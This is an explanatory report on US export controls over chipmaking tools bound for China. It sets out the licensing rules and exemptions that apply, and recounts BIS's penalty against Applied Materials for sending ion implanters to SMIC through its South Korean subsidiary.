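# Chip equipment export controls on China: sales through overseas subsidiaries, and how far Chinese factories can replace restricted tools

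## How chip factories depend on specialised tools, and what the controls restrict

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns blank silicon discs into working chips. Chip factories, usually called fabs, buy these machines from a small group of toolmakers, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese. Since 2018 the United States has used that dependence to hold back Chinese production of advanced chips, first by cutting off individual Chinese companies and later by barring whole classes of machine from China. It is mainly worried about the processors that train and run AI systems, and how the Chinese military could use them. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own controls, which only partly overlap with the American ones.

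In early December 2026, Congress was close to tightening controls on chip tools further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act, a bill that would do this, to the annual defence bill. Judging whether such a measure will work requires some knowledge of the machines and who buys them.

### A wafer's path through a fab

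Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that is 300 millimetres across in every fab (chip factory) that makes advanced chips. The fab builds the chips in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring that connects them above. For each layer, the wafer goes through much the same sequence of machines, and making an advanced chip means repeating that sequence dozens of times.

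The loop usually starts with deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material over the wafer. The most precise tools add the film one layer of atoms at a time. The main suppliers of deposition tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The next step is lithography. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive resin, and a scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it through a patterned plate called a photomask. A developing chemical then washes away part of the resin and leaves a stencil. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography by a wide margin, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* describes it as the world's only supplier of scanners that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation of scanners uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, and its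 best version, the immersion scanner, prints through a layer of water to sharpen the image. ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion scanners.

An etching tool cuts the stencil's pattern into the film below, usually with a plasma of ionised gas, and must stop at the right depth across billions of features. Lam Research leads the market, followed by Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. An ion implanter changes the silicon's electrical properties by firing charged atoms into it at a controlled dose and depth. Applied Materials had about 63 per cent of implanter sales in 2024 and Axcelis, also American, had about 21 per cent, according to *Global Ion Implantation Equipment for Semiconductors Market Growth 2025-2031*, from the market-research vendor MarketPublishers.

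Between these steps the wafer needs cleaning, because a stray particle can ruin a chip. Screen Holdings of Japan is the largest specialist in cleaning tools. The wafer also needs polishing, because each new film leaves the surface uneven and a scanner cannot focus on an uneven surface. Applied Materials and Ebara of Japan sell most of the polishing machines. Applied Materials says it leads the field, but Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, is suspicious of this claim because he found earlier company claims about market share overstated. Measurement and inspection tools check the width and alignment of features and look for defects, so that engineers can correct a drifting process before it spoils thousands of wafers. Castellano describes KLA, another American company, as the dominant supplier of these tools.

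The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book, gives a rough split of spending on wafer-processing equipment in which lithography takes 36 per cent, deposition 25, etching 20 and measurement 12 to 15, with implanters, cleaning tools and other equipment making up the rest. Share of spending is a poor guide to importance. A fab without implanters cannot make transistors, however many lithography scanners it owns, so a government can do damage by withholding a fairly cheap machine if the fab cannot buy one elsewhere.

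Five companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. He puts tools at 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and argues for stricter ones, but TechInsights also ranks these five companies at the top in both 2024 and 2025, in a market that reached $136.2 billion in 2025. McGuire's claim that the five make every advanced lithography tool is too strong. He says himself that Japanese firms make some of the DUV scanners that advanced production needs, and Tokyo Electron, the only Japanese company among the five, does not sell scanners.

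### Nodes, and why AI processors need advanced ones

Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing by its node, such as 28 nm, 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once matched a physical length on the transistor, but it now only ranks generations. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area.

That density matters a great deal for AI because training or running a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which a processor carries out in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic circuits. A denser process fits more of those circuits on a chip and uses less electricity for each operation. Designers cannot get the same result by making the chip bigger, because a scanner exposes a patch of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. They can join several chips in one package, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*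 (2025) lists among the possible ways round the controls. Data centre owners can also install more processors and pay the larger power bill. Both options cost money and use up wafers, which are scarce at a restricted fab.

Chinese fabs have reached 7 nm with DUV scanners by multi-patterning, or building one dense layer through several exposures. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that without EUV scanners they should in principle be unable to make chips at 3 nm or 2 nm. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that the best Chinese AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one, and calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps that this would fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. Roadmaps slip, and differences in design and memory account for part of any such gap, so these figures do not measure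 the effect of the tool controls alone.

US export rules set separate thresholds for logic, DRAM and NAND chips, and a chip past the threshold for its type is an advanced-node chip. Logic chips compute, DRAM is the fast working memory in every computer, and NAND is used for long-term storage. An AI processor is a logic chip that sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build from DRAM.

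### The controls so far

American policy has had to serve conflicting aims. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* identifies three behind the rules of 2022 and 2023: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it obtaining or making alternatives, and to protect American firms' income by letting them go on selling less advanced technology. The second aim is the reason for controlling tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, described production inside China as another means of obtaining the chips it had stopped American firms from selling, in the preamble to its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. The third aim is why the controls are complicated. McGuire notes that the Biden administration could have barred every tool containing American technology, in effect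 every tool in the world, but chose a targeted approach worked out with allies.

The earliest step came in 2018, when the Commerce Department put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, its register of organisations that may receive items under US export rules only with a licence. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business. The main measures since then are these:

- July 2019: The Dutch government, under American persuasion, cancelled ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. No Chinese fab has been able to buy one since.
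- December 2020: The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List. The strictest terms covered only equipment needed uniquely for chips at 10 nm and below.
- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips and the tools essential for making advanced-node chips, across the whole of China. It also restricted what Americans could do to support advanced production there, and American toolmakers stopped servicing machines in the fabs concerned.
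- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own controls on advanced tools. The Dutch ones extended from EUV to the most capable DUV scanners.
- October 2023: BIS added more types of tool and applied the licence requirement to Macau and to other countries under US arms embargoes.
- December 2024: BIS added further tools and high-bandwidth memory, and extended its reach to many foreign-made machines on the ground that they contain, or depend on, American technology. It put 140 more organisations on the Entity List and marked 16 for especially tight restrictions on equipment. Tools from 33 allied countries, the Netherlands and Japan among them, stayed exempt from the extended reach.

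The most recent BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule mainly concerns Chinese use of AI chips in data centres abroad, though it also touches on the design and fabrication of advanced chips.

Sellers need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List, which officials may grant. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, when both were already on the list or about to join it. The goal of the policy also changed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep as large a lead over China as possible, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead. Equipment that had been acceptable to sell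 was now a problem.

### The main Chinese fabs

A handful of companies account for most of the argument over who should be able to buy tools.

- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's biggest chip manufacturer and makes logic chips to other firms' designs. Its SMIC South fab in Shanghai has the country's largest 7 nm line, and the company makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.
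- Hua Hong, a group backed by the Shanghai government, makes mostly older kinds of chip for outside customers. Its affiliate Huali is the one that worries American officials: McGuire reported in November 2025 that Huali was developing a 7 nm process and was not on the Entity List.
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM, with its main sites in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai. It too was absent from the list when McGuire testified. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, in *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*, reported that CXMT began mass production of fifth-generation DRAM in September 2026 without EUV scanners.
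- YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND and is on the Entity List, although its subsidiary XMC has easier licensing terms.
- Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend processors, has a cluster of fabs tied to it. The government has listed some, such as Peng Chip and SwaySure, and not others. McGuire says that the unlisted ones often stand across the street from the listed ones.

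Foreign companies, including South Korean memory makers, also run fabs in China. In October 2023 BIS exempted some plants without a Chinese majority owner from certain controls, so a machine shipped to China has not necessarily gone to a Chinese chipmaker.

### What a control has to get right

A government that wants to keep an ion implanter or an etching tool out of a 7 nm production line needs a rule that passes three tests. If the rule fails any one of them, the factory may still get the machine or something that does the same job.

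American toolmakers build some of their machines abroad. Applied Materials says that half of its manufacturing takes place in Singapore, according to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A control on exports from American soil does not cover a machine assembled in Singapore, so officials need another legal basis for authority over it, such as the American parts or technology it contains.

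The policy still allows sales for older chips, so applying it requires telling advanced fabs from ordinary ones, which is difficult because the two use many of the same machines. For example, SMIC's newer sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin are publicly described as 28 nm plants, but McGuire says there is evidence of work well below 28 nm. Barring a type of tool from the whole country removes the need to tell fabs apart, but it also denies that tool to makers of car and appliance chips.

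When an American firm is barred from selling a tool to a Chinese fab, a Dutch or Japanese competitor may still be free to sell an equivalent, and Chinese toolmakers are improving. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment bought by fabs in China at 9.6 per cent in 2023, and also cites an estimate of 15 per cent from the research firm Bernstein. The Hindustan Times reports that Bernstein's figure for 2026 is over a quarter. These are shares of spending on all tools for all types of chip, and CSIS found that the Chinese machines were almost entirely confined to older nodes. A particular American machine on a 7 nm line could be much easier or much harder to replace than these averages suggest.

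## Working out whether a shipment needs a US licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which give it several grounds for controlling the sale of a machine built abroad. An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has authority over it. Under the April 2026 version of BIS's *Part 734*, such an item needs a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one. Most American goods go to China without a licence, although all of them are subject to the EAR.

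A toolmaker can work out its position by going through five questions:

1. Is the tool in the United States, or is it of American origin?
2. If a foreign plant built it, do controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value?
3. Does a foreign direct product rule cover it, because American technology, software or machines helped to make the tool or its parts?
4. Does the destination, the buyer or the intended use trigger a licence requirement?
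5. Is the seller, or anyone working on the sale, a "US person"?

A tool is subject to the EAR if it is of US origin, contains enough controlled US content or is covered by a foreign direct product rule. Whether the seller then needs a licence depends on where the tool is going, who is buying it and what they will use it for. The restriction on US persons applies to people and companies rather than tools, so it can stop an American from helping with a tool over which BIS has no other authority.

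### Origin and American content

Anything in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods in transit between two foreign countries. Anything of American origin is too, wherever it is. An etching tool built in California is still subject to the EAR after a fab in Hefei has installed it. Passing through a third country doesn't change this, which matters for the implanters Applied Materials sent to SMIC through South Korea.

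The oldest test for a tool built abroad is the de minimis rule. The tool is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts and bundled software make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for embargoed countries such as Iran, but 25 per cent for China. Broadly, a part counts only if it would need a licence if the toolmaker shipped it to China separately. A $4 million tool from a Malaysian plant would fall below the threshold with $900,000 of controlled American parts (22.5 per cent) and exceed it with $1.1 million (27.5 per cent).

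The seller does this calculation itself. For a physical machine, the calculation excludes design work and process knowledge, which are much of the American contribution to a tool. A toolmaker that designs an etcher in California and builds it in Malaysia from Asian parts can therefore stay well below the 25 per cent threshold.

BIS has removed the threshold for certain chip tools, so a small amount of American content is enough to bring them under the EAR. One exception covers a class of immersion scanner bound for the production of advanced logic chips. It does not apply if the country that first exported the scanner has put it on its own control list. Japan did that in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the exception now gives the United States little control over their scanners. The other exceptions, introduced in December 2024, bring a foreign tool under the EAR if it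 contains even one American-origin chip of a type on the US control list. They cover the same tools and customers as the two rules that BIS introduced at the same time.

### The equipment rule and the Footnote 5 rule

A foreign direct product rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over a foreign-made item because of the American technology behind it. BIS has such rules for Iran, Russia and advanced AI chips, among others. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains in its preamble why BIS was adding two for chip tools. Chinese companies of concern were still buying tools made outside the United States, and those tools depended on American technology, either in their manufacture or in components such as chips. A machine that needed a licence when shipped from an American plant could reach the same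 Chinese fab without one when shipped from another country.

The equipment rule covers a short list of the most sensitive tools when they are bound for Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The list includes certain etching, deposition, lithography and cleaning tools, along with equipment for EUV work. Unless an exemption applies, the seller needs a licence whoever the buyer is, whether the tool is going to SMIC's 7 nm line or to a fab that makes chips for washing machines.

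The Footnote 5 rule covers a much wider range of chip tools than the equipment rule, including ordinary ones, but only when certain companies are involved. BIS marks these companies with a footnote on the Entity List. The rule applies if a marked company takes part in the sale in any role, such as purchaser, consignee or end user, or if the tool will go into equipment that a marked company makes or orders. The Footnote 5 list leaves out the tools on the equipment rule's list because that rule already covers them for the whole country. Ion implanters are only on the Footnote 5 list, so neither rule covers a foreign-built implanter sold to a Chinese fab if no marked company is involved.

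Both rules took effect on 2 December 2024, and toolmakers had until the end of that month to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued amendments and clarifications the following January. By April 2026, Part 734 had extended the Footnote 5 rule beyond marked companies to buyers at any facility in China that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, whether or not the company is on a list. The extension applies only if the seller knows or has reason to know about that production. It does not mention NAND, so the rule still applies to a NAND plant only if BIS has marked the company.

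### How a single chip can decide the matter

Being on the right list and going to the right buyer is not enough to bring a foreign tool under either rule. The tool also needs a link to American technology, which it can have in any of three ways:

- Its maker produced it directly from controlled American technology or software.
- It came from a foreign plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself a product of American technology.
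- It contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The equipment and Footnote 5 rules are unusual because a component can make an item subject to the EAR. BIS's rules for Russia, Iran and advanced AI chips depend on how the manufacturer made the item itself. If a Japanese company designed an etching tool in Japan and built it there with Japanese machines, the tool could still be subject to the EAR under the equipment and Footnote 5 rules because of a chip in its control unit.

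Almost any chip in a tool is enough to meet the test, because BIS counts test equipment as essential equipment and counts assembly, testing and packaging as stages in producing a chip. For example, a tool meets the test if it contains a controller chip that a Taiwanese fab made and a packaging plant tested on one machine built from the relevant American technology.

Few toolmakers could trace the history of every chip they buy, so BIS added a presumption. It concluded from its own assessment of supply-chain data that American tools, or foreign tools made with American technology, are so common in chip plants that any chip can be presumed to have touched at least one. Legally, this is a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before making the sale. An exporter may still try to prove that its chips came from a line without American technology, but this would be hard. BIS's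 premise is plausible because American companies lead in several of the steps every chip goes through, but it would become less so if chip plants began to run without American equipment.

### Where the tool ships from, and who owns the seller

If BIS had applied this test everywhere, it would have claimed the power to block nearly every Dutch and Japanese chip tool sold to the Chinese fabs concerned. It avoided this by exempting the 33 allied countries listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), in a copy from May 2026, lists the same 33. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States are not on the list.

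BIS justified the list by saying that these governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and have the power to control chip tools themselves. That cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea is not on the list but also belongs to the main such body, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, a company shipping from one of the 33 countries is exempt from the equipment rule and needs no American licence, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another place the rule covers. An American toolmaker's plant in Germany qualifies just as a German company would. Exporters elsewhere can also qualify if their government has put the same tools on its own control list and applies the same policy when it reviews licence applications. Malaysia or Singapore could exempt its exporters this way.

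For the tools on the equipment rule's list, the United States has largely left decisions on Japanese and Dutch exports to those countries' governments. The Footnote 5 rule does not change this, because it excludes these tools.

The Footnote 5 rule has its own exemptions, which depend partly on who owns the seller. BIS also set stricter terms for a middle tier of tools under the code 3B993, which includes the immersion scanners mentioned above. When BIS issued the rule, the requirements for sales to a Footnote 5 company were as follows.

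| Tool ships from | Seller's ultimate parent is in | Ordinary tools | 3B993 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 exempt countries, such as Japan | Any country except China and other arms-embargoed places | No licence | No licence |
| One of the 33 exempt countries | China or another arms-embargoed place | No licence | Licence |
| South Korea, or another close partner outside the 33 | Any country except China and other arms-embargoed places | No licence | Licence, unless the exporting country has equivalent controls |
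| Elsewhere, such as Malaysia or Singapore | One of the 33 exempt countries | No licence | Licence |
| Elsewhere, such as Malaysia or Singapore | Any other country, including the United States | Licence | Licence |

An American company's plant in Malaysia needs a licence to sell an ordinary tool to a marked fab, while a Japanese company's plant there apparently does not. The Japanese case is somewhat uncertain because the wording also mentions where the exporter itself is headquartered, and a Malaysian subsidiary might count as headquartered in Malaysia. But BIS wrote a separate, lighter requirement for sellers with parent companies in the exempt countries, which would make little sense if the parent's location did not matter.

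Where a tool ships from can matter as much as ownership. Under these terms, an American toolmaker could ship an ordinary tool to a marked fab from South Korea without a licence, but would need one to ship the same tool from Singapore. The control is meant to stop American companies from using foreign plants to supply restricted fabs, but it works only for plants in some countries.

The exemptions cover only tools that are subject to the EAR because of these two rules or the zero-threshold provisions that go with them. The list of 33 countries therefore doesn't exempt an American-built tool in a Japanese warehouse, which is still of American origin, or a Japanese tool with 30 per cent controlled American parts, which is still over the de minimis threshold.

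BIS also applied the Footnote 5 requirement to transfers inside China, so the owner of a tool already in the country can need a licence to sell it to a Footnote 5 fab. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab that was always its intended user does not count as a transfer. Read literally, the requirement seems to cover a Chinese toolmaker selling its own machine to a Footnote 5 fab in China, since that machine will also contain chips. American officials have little means of enforcing the requirement when neither company needs their goodwill.

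### Restricted buyers and uses

The Entity List is simpler to apply to tools that are subject to the EAR on ordinary grounds. Each company's entry lists the items that need a licence, which for the main chipmakers is nearly everything.

BIS created a licence exception, called Restricted Fabrication Facility, for some sales to Entity List fabs that make older chips. A seller may use it if the buyer's entry on the list refers to it. Only one buyer qualified when the exception began. The exception does not cover the more sensitive tools, and nobody may use equipment shipped under it to make advanced chips. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the buyer is not using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS expected 306 advance notifications and 102 annual reports a year, which suggests that it foresaw regular trade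 with this one buyer.

As another concession under the Footnote 5 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case when a foreign machine does the same job as the controlled tool and needs no American licence, unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a different policy. An American company that loses a sale to a Japanese rival can therefore use this to argue for a licence, and its case is stronger the more easily allied companies can supply the tool.

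A sale to an unlisted company can still need a licence because of what the fab makes. Section 744.23 of the EAR restricts items that are subject to the EAR and bound for a facility in China that makes advanced-node chips. For chip tools, it also applies when the exporter does not know whether the facility makes such chips. American origin therefore matters when the seller is unsure about a fab. An exporter in California has to apply for a licence, while the Footnote 5 extension covers a foreign-built tool only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, about the advanced production.

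Sellers also have to consider whether the buyer may be standing in for someone else. Several of the warning signs BIS published in 2024 concern this. One is a distributor with no factory ordering a machine that suppliers normally customise for the fab. Another is a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a listed company the supplier used to sell to. A third is a new customer asking for equipment designed for a former customer that is now on the list. In each case the seller has to investigate before going further.

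### The suspended affiliates rule

A chipmaker on the Entity List can put its next fab into a new, unlisted subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address this with its affiliates rule of 30 September 2025, which automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (BIS, 2025). If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a fab and another owned 25 per cent, the restrictions would cover the fab even if it was not itself listed. For the Footnote 5 rule to cover it, only one of those owners would need to have the footnote.

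The affiliates rule is not in force in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) calls this the Busan Agreement and reports that the two governments extended it in September 2026 until 10 January 2027. BIS then extended the suspension to the same date in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

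The law firm Dechert points out in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that BIS has not withdrawn or rewritten the rule, and that it will come back into effect when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

A reader who checked only the regulations in April 2026 could have wrongly concluded that the 50 per cent rule applied, because the official text of Part 734 still included its wording. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff also found the 2025 suspension confusing, because it seemed to suspend only some of the amendments and identified them by numbers up to 29, although the original rule contained 17. The November 2026 extension is clearer and covers the amendments to all five affected parts of the regulations.

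While the suspension lasts, exporters have to check whether the buyer itself is listed, because a majority-owned subsidiary that BIS has not listed does not automatically come under its parent's restrictions. Shared managers and inherited orders are still warning signs. Even if the rule were in force, it would depend on shareholdings, so it would not cover a fab that relies on a listed company for orders and engineers but has other owners. Whether it would cover the unlisted fabs that McGuire ties to Huawei depends on who owns them.

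### US persons

The EAR also restrict what Americans may do, even with goods that are not subject to the regulations. Under the October 2022 controls, US persons need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. Support includes shipping a tool, helping to arrange the shipment, and servicing the tool afterwards.

The definition of a US person has long covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. It includes the foreign branches of American companies, because a branch is legally part of the company. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the country where it is incorporated. An American toolmaker's Singapore branch is therefore a US person, but its wholly owned Singapore subsidiary is not a US person under this definition.

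This matters because large toolmakers commonly operate abroad through locally incorporated companies. Such a subsidiary could sell an advanced Chinese fab a tool that is outside the EAR, but its American managers and engineers are themselves US persons and could not work on the sale unless an exception in section 744.6 applied. The parent company is also a US person, so it could break the rule if its California headquarters approved the order or sent engineers to install the machine, even though the subsidiary had not. A company could keep the sale fully separate from its American side, but this would be awkward if most of its designers and product specialists were in the United States.

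### Four sales compared

The table below applies these rules to an ordinary etching tool and a more sensitive one. The ordinary tool is outside the equipment rule's list and the 3B993 tier, but the Footnote 5 list covers it. It contains chips, and the foreign-built versions have less than 25 per cent controlled American content. In every case, the exporter knows what each fab makes, no licence exception applies, and no Americans work on the sales from abroad. The unlisted fabs have two columns because the April 2026 text treats advanced logic and DRAM plants differently from the rest.

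| Tool and seller | Footnote 5 fab | Unlisted fab making advanced logic or DRAM chips | Unlisted fab making only older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ordinary etching tool built in California | Licence, under the Entity List | Licence, because of the end use | No licence |
| (b) The same tool built by an American company's Malaysian subsidiary | Licence, under the Footnote 5 rule | Licence under the April 2026 text; none under the rule as issued in December 2024 | No licence, and the tool is not subject to the EAR |
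| (c) The same tool built by a Japanese company in Japan | No American licence, because Japan is exempt | No American licence, if the same exemption applies | No American licence |
| (d) Tool on the equipment rule's list, built in Malaysia | Licence, under the equipment rule | Licence, under the equipment rule | Licence, under the equipment rule |

US export controls do not cover the subsidiary's sale of the ordinary tool from Malaysia to an unlisted fab making only older chips. The California plant needs no licence to sell to that customer either, but its machine stays subject to the EAR for as long as it exists, so BIS keeps authority over it if the owner later moves it to an advanced line. The Malaysian machine becomes subject to the EAR only if a later buyer or use meets the conditions of one of the foreign direct product rules.

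The older-chip column also applies only if the seller is right that the fab makes older chips, which is uncertain at SMIC's newer 28 nm sites. A California exporter with doubts about such a site would need a licence. A Malaysian subsidiary could sell to an unlisted company there without one, unless the evidence gave it reason to know that the site was not an older-chip fab. Much of the difference in how the rules treat American and foreign plants therefore depends on what officials can prove a seller knew.

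The gap was wider when the Footnote 5 rule depended entirely on whether the buyer was listed by name. Under the original wording, a Malaysian subsidiary could have sold ordinary tools to the unlisted CXMT for any line, however advanced, while the same sale from California needed a licence once the line crossed the DRAM threshold. Extending the rule to unlisted logic and DRAM facilities closes most of that gap on paper. The extended rule still does not cover sales to unlisted plants making advanced NAND, and it would not cover a Japanese competitor's sales if Japan's exemption carries over.

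Row (c) shows how the exemption disadvantages American companies. The Japanese toolmaker can sell the ordinary tool to a marked fab without a US licence, although Japan may require its own. Its American competitor needs a US licence for the same sale, whether it ships from California or Malaysia.

BIS could also require a licence for the uncontrolled sale by notifying the company directly, under Part 734, that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rules and need a licence. If an official gives the notice orally, BIS must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS used private notices, known as is-informed letters, for sales to Hua Hong. They are quick because BIS does not have to publish a rule, but each one binds only the company that receives it, so competitors without a letter can go on selling.

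## The Applied Materials case: implanters sent to SMIC through South Korea

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC without US licences. The company had started building the machines in Massachusetts and finished them at its subsidiary in South Korea, and it believed this made them foreign products outside the EAR. The fullest account is BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which the agency published with its charges and the settlement agreement. Applied Materials admitted the conduct, and BIS quotes internal company messages that show why managers moved the work.

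### How the work moved to South Korea

Varian Semiconductor Equipment, which Applied Materials bought in 2011, builds the company's implanters at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The plant makes the working part of each machine as three or four modules, such as the end station, which handles the wafer. Before the restrictions, it shipped the modules directly to SMIC's fabs in several boxes, under a single order and bill. Each implanter also needed an outer enclosure and a factory interface, which provide automation and safety features. Applied Materials had these made in Asia and shipped them to the fab from Singapore.

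Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools of various kinds from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence.

In spring 2020 the company's trade compliance staff, the Global Trade Group, began planning for the possibility that Washington would restrict sales to SMIC as a military end user. They devised a process they called "dual-build". When SMIC ordered an implanter, the company would build part of it in Gloucester and send the unfinished modules to South Korea, along with the parts needed to complete them, including power supplies, controllers and software. The Korean subsidiary, which until then had mainly refurbished used implanters, would finish and test the modules and ship them to China.

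Applied Materials made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for implanters and certain other items bound for SMIC, because of the risk of military end use. The next day a managing director at Varian told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. Over the following six months the company expanded the Korean site and the premises of a local contractor that supplied some of the labour. In December the Commerce Department put SMIC and six of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

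Applied Materials was also applying for licences to ship implanters to SMIC directly from Gloucester. It enlarged that plant and kept supplying every other customer from it, sending only SMIC's new implanters through South Korea.

### The 56 violations

The 54 completed shipments, worth $118.5 million, left South Korea between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments, which it valued at about $3.9 million each, bringing the total to 56 violations and about $126 million. One attempt was in November 2020, when the is-informed letter applied but SMIC was not yet on the Entity List. The other was in July 2022. The risk-data company Kharon points out that BIS does not explain why neither shipment went through.

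The schedule of violations that BIS attached to its charges gives the buyer and value for each shipment. Added up, the completed ones went to these companies:

| SMIC company | Shipments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SMNC, Beijing | 29 | $63.3 million |
| SMIC Shenzhen | 10 | $22.2 million |
| SMIC South, Shanghai | 8 | $19.5 million |
| SMIC Tianjin | 5 | $10.0 million |
| SMIC Shanghai | 1 | $2.0 million |
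| SMIC Beijing | 1 | $1.4 million |

All six companies were on the Entity List by then, so a shipment to any of them needed a licence whatever chips the buyer made. BIS therefore did not have to find out what each fab produced, or show that any implanter went into SMIC South's 7 nm line.

### The customs test that the company applied

The EAR cover a foreign-made machine only if its controlled US content exceeds the de minimis threshold or it falls under a foreign direct product rule. The Global Trade Group therefore first had to decide whether an implanter finished in South Korea was foreign-made. It used the substantial transformation test, which US customs law applies to imports.

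Under that test, an article takes the origin of the country where manufacturing last gave it a new name, character or use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* explains that the complexity of the work and the hours of labour can both count towards this. The Global Trade Group relied heavily on the hours worked in South Korea. It set the company's software to block shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment met a checklist the group had drawn up.

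The phrase "substantial transformation" does not appear in the EAR. Collmann Griffin, a trade lawyer and former BIS official, told Kharon that the regulations cover items of US origin without defining origin, and that Applied Materials had filled the gap with a test from customs law. He thought this was a mistake because the two areas of law have different purposes. Tariffs protect domestic industry from imports and traditionally had little to do with national security. Assembling a machine in South Korea may change the duty an importer owes on it without making it any less useful to SMIC.

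ArentFox Schiff suggests that customs officials might have treated the same implanter as Korean if someone had imported it into the United States, even though BIS treated it as American for export.

### Why BIS treated the machines as American

BIS concluded that the work done in South Korea did not change the implanters' US origin, so they were still subject to the EAR when they left that country. Production had begun in Massachusetts in response to an order from SMIC. The Gloucester plant had then shipped practically all the remaining parts, including those of foreign origin, solely to complete that order.

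The 25 per cent de minimis threshold did not help the company because it applies only to foreign-made machines, and BIS found that the work in South Korea had not made the implanters foreign-made. BIS added that labour costs do not count in the calculation anyway.

Some modules did not change at all in South Korea. The subsidiary kept the high-current implanters' "facilities" module in storage until it shipped the rest. The company's lawyers said that a high-voltage power supply, a cable and some minor parts may occasionally have reached South Korea without passing through Gloucester. BIS recorded this but did not think it enough to change the machines' origin.

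In BIS's view, Applied Materials did not need a licence to supply SMIC with the enclosures and factory interfaces, even though nobody could safely run the implanter without them. The company had them made in Asia and sent them from Singapore to China without bringing them into the United States, and neither the de minimis rule nor the foreign direct product rules of the time applied to them. BIS left their value out of the $126 million.

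### Motive and rival suppliers

Applied Materials had a strong financial reason to keep SMIC supplied. It estimated its annual revenue from selling implanters to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million, and the cost of losing all of SMIC's business at more than $1 billion a year. As the licence applications dragged on, managers worried that approval would come too late or not at all. In January 2021 a Varian managing director wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door" with offers of immediate delivery. The company made the South Korean plan its first priority.

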